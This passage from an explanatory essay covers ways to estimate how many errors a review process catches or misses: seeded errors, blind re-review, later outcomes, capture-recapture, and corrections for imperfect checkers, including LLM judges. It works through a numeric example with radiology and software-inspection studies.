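| 90 in easy cases, 10 in hard | 94 | 442 | 26 |
| 31 in easy cases, 69 in hard | 72 | 580 | 164 |

Seeded errors have to be split between easy and hard cases in the same proportion as real errors, 69% of which are in hard cases. The mistake in the middle row is easy to make because 90% of the cases in the workload are easy. An organisation that doesn't know how its real errors are split can still report separate detection rates for easy and hard cases.

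Realistic errors are difficult to invent. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Musa and others that seeded software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Real mistakes from the past are a better source. In the experiments that Briand and colleagues analysed, researchers reinserted defects that developers had originally made in the documents. But a collection of past mistakes leaves out any that nobody found.

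Each seeded case needs a first verdict that looks like the usual decision-maker's, or the test will not measure deference. The organisation also has to mix in correct verdicts, as it would when comparing candidate reviewers, and pay for the reviewer's time on cases that need no decision. With 100 seeded errors in hard cases, a measured detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Seeding many more errors would narrow that margin, but it could also make the reviewer more alert, as probe trials do, and raise the measured rate above the normal one.

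### Blind re-review of a random sample

An organisation can instead have another person judge a random sample of cases that have already been reviewed. This checker should not know the earlier verdicts. This tests the review on real cases, which may contain kinds of error that nobody thought to seed.

The main drawback of checking a random sample is that most of the effort goes into cases with no error. If reviewers correctly settled every disagreement in the workload, 164 errors would remain, and a random sample of 500 cases would contain about eight of them.

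The checker also makes mistakes. A checker with the same error rates as the earlier judges would dispute about 31 of the 500 verdicts, but only five of those verdicts would be wrong. The true remaining error rate is 1.6%, but the organisation would estimate 6.2% if it counted every dispute as an error, and 1.0% if it investigated the disputes and always found the right answer.

A better sample would include 250 hard cases and 250 easy ones. It would contain about 40 errors instead of eight. The organisation would then have to weight the results, since hard cases make up only a tenth of the workload.

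Many American radiologists take part in RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review programme. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports that Itri and colleagues criticise the programme because it lacks blinding, its reviewers often disagree, and random sampling is inefficient. They recommend collecting instructive errors in other ways. This may teach radiologists better, but it cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows what share of all errors those methods would find.

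### Later outcomes

Sometimes later events reveal the right answer, as when a woman develops cancer after a normal mammogram. This evidence does not depend on another judge's reading of the same image. But it can take years to arrive, and by then the organisation may have changed its reviewers or its model.

The first verdict can also determine which outcomes anyone learns about. Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, point out that patients generally have a definitive test only after a radiologist has found something suspicious. The test can therefore reveal false positives but rarely false negatives.

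Suppose 100 women with faint tumours attend screening and the radiologists recall 60. Biopsies soon confirm those 60 cancers, and at that point the service knows of no misses. If 25 of the other 40 cancers are diagnosed within two years, the detection rate will appear to be 60 out of 85, or 71%, when the true rate is 60%.

Banks have the same problem with loans, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. A bank could find out by approving a few of them at random, but it would lose money on some of those loans.

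An outcome can also make a radiologist look worse than they were. Äijö and colleagues note that a definitive test may find disease that was not visible in the original image. Some cases, such as the essay on the cusp between a 7 and an 8, have no later outcome.

### Capture-recapture

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate of how many errors both missed. The method began as a way to count animals. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013), Petersen devised it in 1896 for fish migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark, and Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl.

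A biologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the biologist infers that the first catch was about a quarter of the population. In review, the errors that one reviewer finds are the marked fish, and the errors that the other reviewer finds are the next catch.

In the workload, two independent reviewers would each find about 416 of the 580 errors, and 317 of these would be the same:

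| | Second reviewer found | Second reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found | 317 | 99 |
| First reviewer missed | 99 | Unknown |

The standard estimate, known as Lincoln-Petersen, is

estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found, and m is the number that both found. This gives 416 × 416 / 317, or about 547 errors. The reviewers found 516 different errors between them, so the estimate implies that both missed 31. In fact, both missed 64.

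The method underestimates how many errors both reviewers missed because some errors are harder to find than others. The second reviewer found 76% of the errors that the first reviewer found, and the standard estimate assumes that the second reviewer also found 76% of the errors that the first reviewer missed. But the first reviewer had found nearly all the errors in easy cases, so the missed errors were almost all in hard cases, and the second reviewer found only 61% of them.

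Misleading cases make the estimate even worse. If 200 of the hard cases had a difficulty of 80% and the other 800 had a difficulty of 30%, 124 errors would get past both reviewers, but the standard estimate of that number would fall from 31 to 21.

The reviewers must also work independently. If the second reviewer copied the first reviewer's 416 objections, the formula would give 416 × 416 / 416 = 416 errors in total, and the estimate of missed errors would be zero. If the reviewers specialised in different kinds of error, they would find fewer in common and the estimate could be too high.

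Capture-recapture also takes a lot of work, even though its formula is short. Each reviewer would object to about 416 right verdicts as well as about 416 wrong ones, so someone would have to settle about 1,250 disputed cases before anyone could count the errors.

### Corrections for varying difficulty

One of several corrections proposed for software inspections is to group defects of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1993 simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta. In the workload, separate estimates for easy and hard cases would be correct if all the hard cases were equally difficult.

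Often nobody knows in advance how hard a defect is to find, so Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, grouped defects by how many inspectors had found them. They tested this on a text with spelling and grammatical errors. Separating defects found by more than 40% of inspectors from the rest improved the estimate but left it too low. Separating defects found by only one inspector from all others made it too high.

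Other corrections use f₁, the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found, and f₂, the number that exactly two found. For two reviewers, the simplest versions are

jackknife estimate of errors missed = f₁ / 2

Chao's estimate of errors missed = f₁² / (2f₂)

Both treat a large number of errors found by only one reviewer as a sign that there are others nobody found. The table applies these corrections to the workload:

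| Errors that both reviewers missed | All hard cases equally difficult | 200 hard cases misleading |
|---|---|---|
| True number | 64 | 124 |
| Standard estimate | 31 | 21 |
| Separate estimates for easy and hard cases | 64 | 47 |
| Jackknife | 100 | 80 |
| Chao | 63 | 43 |

No correction works in both columns, and an organisation would not know which column described its own cases.

Briand and colleagues tested such methods on NASA software professionals' inspections of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. With two inspectors, the median estimate of the total was 45% too low for the standard method and 52% too low for the jackknife. With three, it was 34% and 28% too low. Chao's median estimate was closer to the true total, but his method occasionally produced enormous overestimates. They concluded that no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors,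 and recommended the jackknife for four or more experienced ones.

They also tried multiplying each estimate by a factor based on the shortfall in other documents. With two inspectors, this almost quadrupled the variance of the jackknife estimates. The estimates for some documents were still much too low, and others became much too high.

A rough estimate may still help a company decide whether to inspect a document again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated this decision and found that Chapman's version of the standard estimate led to better decisions than never reinspecting. Chapman's version corrects for small numbers but not for varying difficulty, so in the workload it would give almost exactly the same total as the standard estimate. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin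 and colleagues) found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience using these methods in practice.

### Estimates from an imperfect checker

If an organisation knows how often its checker errs, it can correct the results of a blind re-review. The basic formula is

true error rate = (a − f) / (d − f)

Here a, d and f are the shares of all verdicts, wrong verdicts and right verdicts that the checker disputes. After the review of the workload, 16% of the verdicts in hard cases are still wrong. A checker who is right about 60% of hard cases, so that d is 0.6 and f is 0.4, would dispute 43.2% of all the verdicts in those cases, and (0.432 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4) gives the correct 16%.

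But the result is very sensitive to small mistakes. If the organisation thought f was 38% instead of 40%, it would estimate the error rate at 24%. If it thought f was 42%, it would get 7%.

Äijö and colleagues propose a method for radiologists that also estimates the checkers' error rates, without needing to know any right answers. They tested it in a simulation of 100 radiologists who graded an abnormality as 0, 1 or 2 and were wrong 17% of the time. Each method could use 9,000 reviews in total, by reviewers whose own error rates were 13%, 17% or 22%:

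| Method | Median estimate of the error rate |
|---|---|
| Count every disagreement with one reviewer as an error | 26.4% |
| Count disagreements with the majority of three reviewers | 19.9% |
| Correct for the reviewers' errors | 16.4% |

For the corrected method, three reviewers examined each of 300 scans, and the researchers used the pattern of agreement to estimate how reliable each kind of verdict was. A single reviewer then checked 81 scans from each radiologist. When a radiologist gave a scan a 0 and the reviewer gave it a 1, the reviewer was right 60% of the time, the radiologist 34%, and neither 6%. The method therefore counts each such disagreement as 0.66 of an error.

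*Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (2023) allows for readers making the same error. In a worked example in its supplement, two readers who agree on a grade are still wrong between 3% and 10% of the time, depending on the grade.

The method is better suited to groups than to individuals. Its estimates for a radiologist with a true error rate of 17% ranged from about 11% to 22%. Six of the seven researchers also list the company Covera Health as an affiliation, so an independent test on real scans would be valuable.

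A more basic problem for hard cases is that the method assumes judges err independently once the true grade is known. The simulation met this assumption, but real scans of the same grade can differ greatly in difficulty. Two judges in the workload disagree on 8.3% of cases. If every case were equally difficult, that would imply that each judge errs on 4.4% of cases, but their true error rate is 5.8%. As with capture-recapture, shared errors make the judges look more accurate than they are.

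Organisations can also combine a few human labels with many verdicts from a model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true error rate together with the model's rates d and f. It uses the human labels to set limits on d and f, then looks for the values within those limits that best fit all the data. For example, if the model caught 40 of 50 errors that people had identified, the method would keep d between about 72% and 85%.

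These limits stop a small sample from producing implausible values, but they bias the estimates if they exclude the true values. On two public datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the average squared error of the estimates by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version with separate limits for different levels of the model's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

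Mistakes about f matter most when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1.6%, the rate after the review of the workload, Shen and colleagues' analysis implies that a small mistake in f biases the estimate about 60 times as much as an equal mistake in d. An organisation should therefore include many correct verdicts among those it has people label.

Their formulas also show that a weak judge adds little. Suppose the organisation has to estimate d and f from its human labels, with no limits on the values of d and f. In hard cases with a 16% error rate, even unlimited verdicts from a model that is right 60% of the time would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 2%. A model that is right 90% of the time would reduce it by about 49%, roughly as much as doubling the number of human labels. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot reveal the labellers' own errors.

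### A minimal report

A report on a review should give separate results for easy and hard cases, with margins of error. The example below is for the workload when a third judge, no better than the other two, settles each disagreement. The organisation has also seeded 100 errors of each kind:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts reviewed | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Seeded errors corrected | 96 of 100 | 36 of 100 |
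| 95% confidence interval | 90% to 98% | 27% to 46% |
| Real verdicts overturned | 176 | 240 |
| Errors introduced | 4 | 96 |

Combining these results into an overall detection rate of 55% would hide the fact that the review corrects only about a third of the errors in hard cases.

Errors that the review introduced are easier to find than errors it missed, because the organisation has a list of every verdict that the review overturned. It could investigate all 176 overturned verdicts in the easy cases and a random 100 of the 240 in the hard ones. If it found that 40 of those 100 had been right originally, it would estimate that the review had introduced 96 errors in hard cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78 to 114.

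The report should also give the share of cases that investigators could not settle because evidence was missing or people disputed the standard. If they could not settle 25 of 100 randomly chosen hard cases, the share would be 25%, with an interval from about 18% to 34%. The organisation should leave these cases out of the detection rate.

Whoever decides whether a case has a settled answer should not know whether the reviewer objected. Otherwise, a manager could take 30 of the 64 seeded errors that the review failed to correct in hard cases and reclassify them as ambiguous. The detection rate would rise from 36% to 51% without any improvement in the review.
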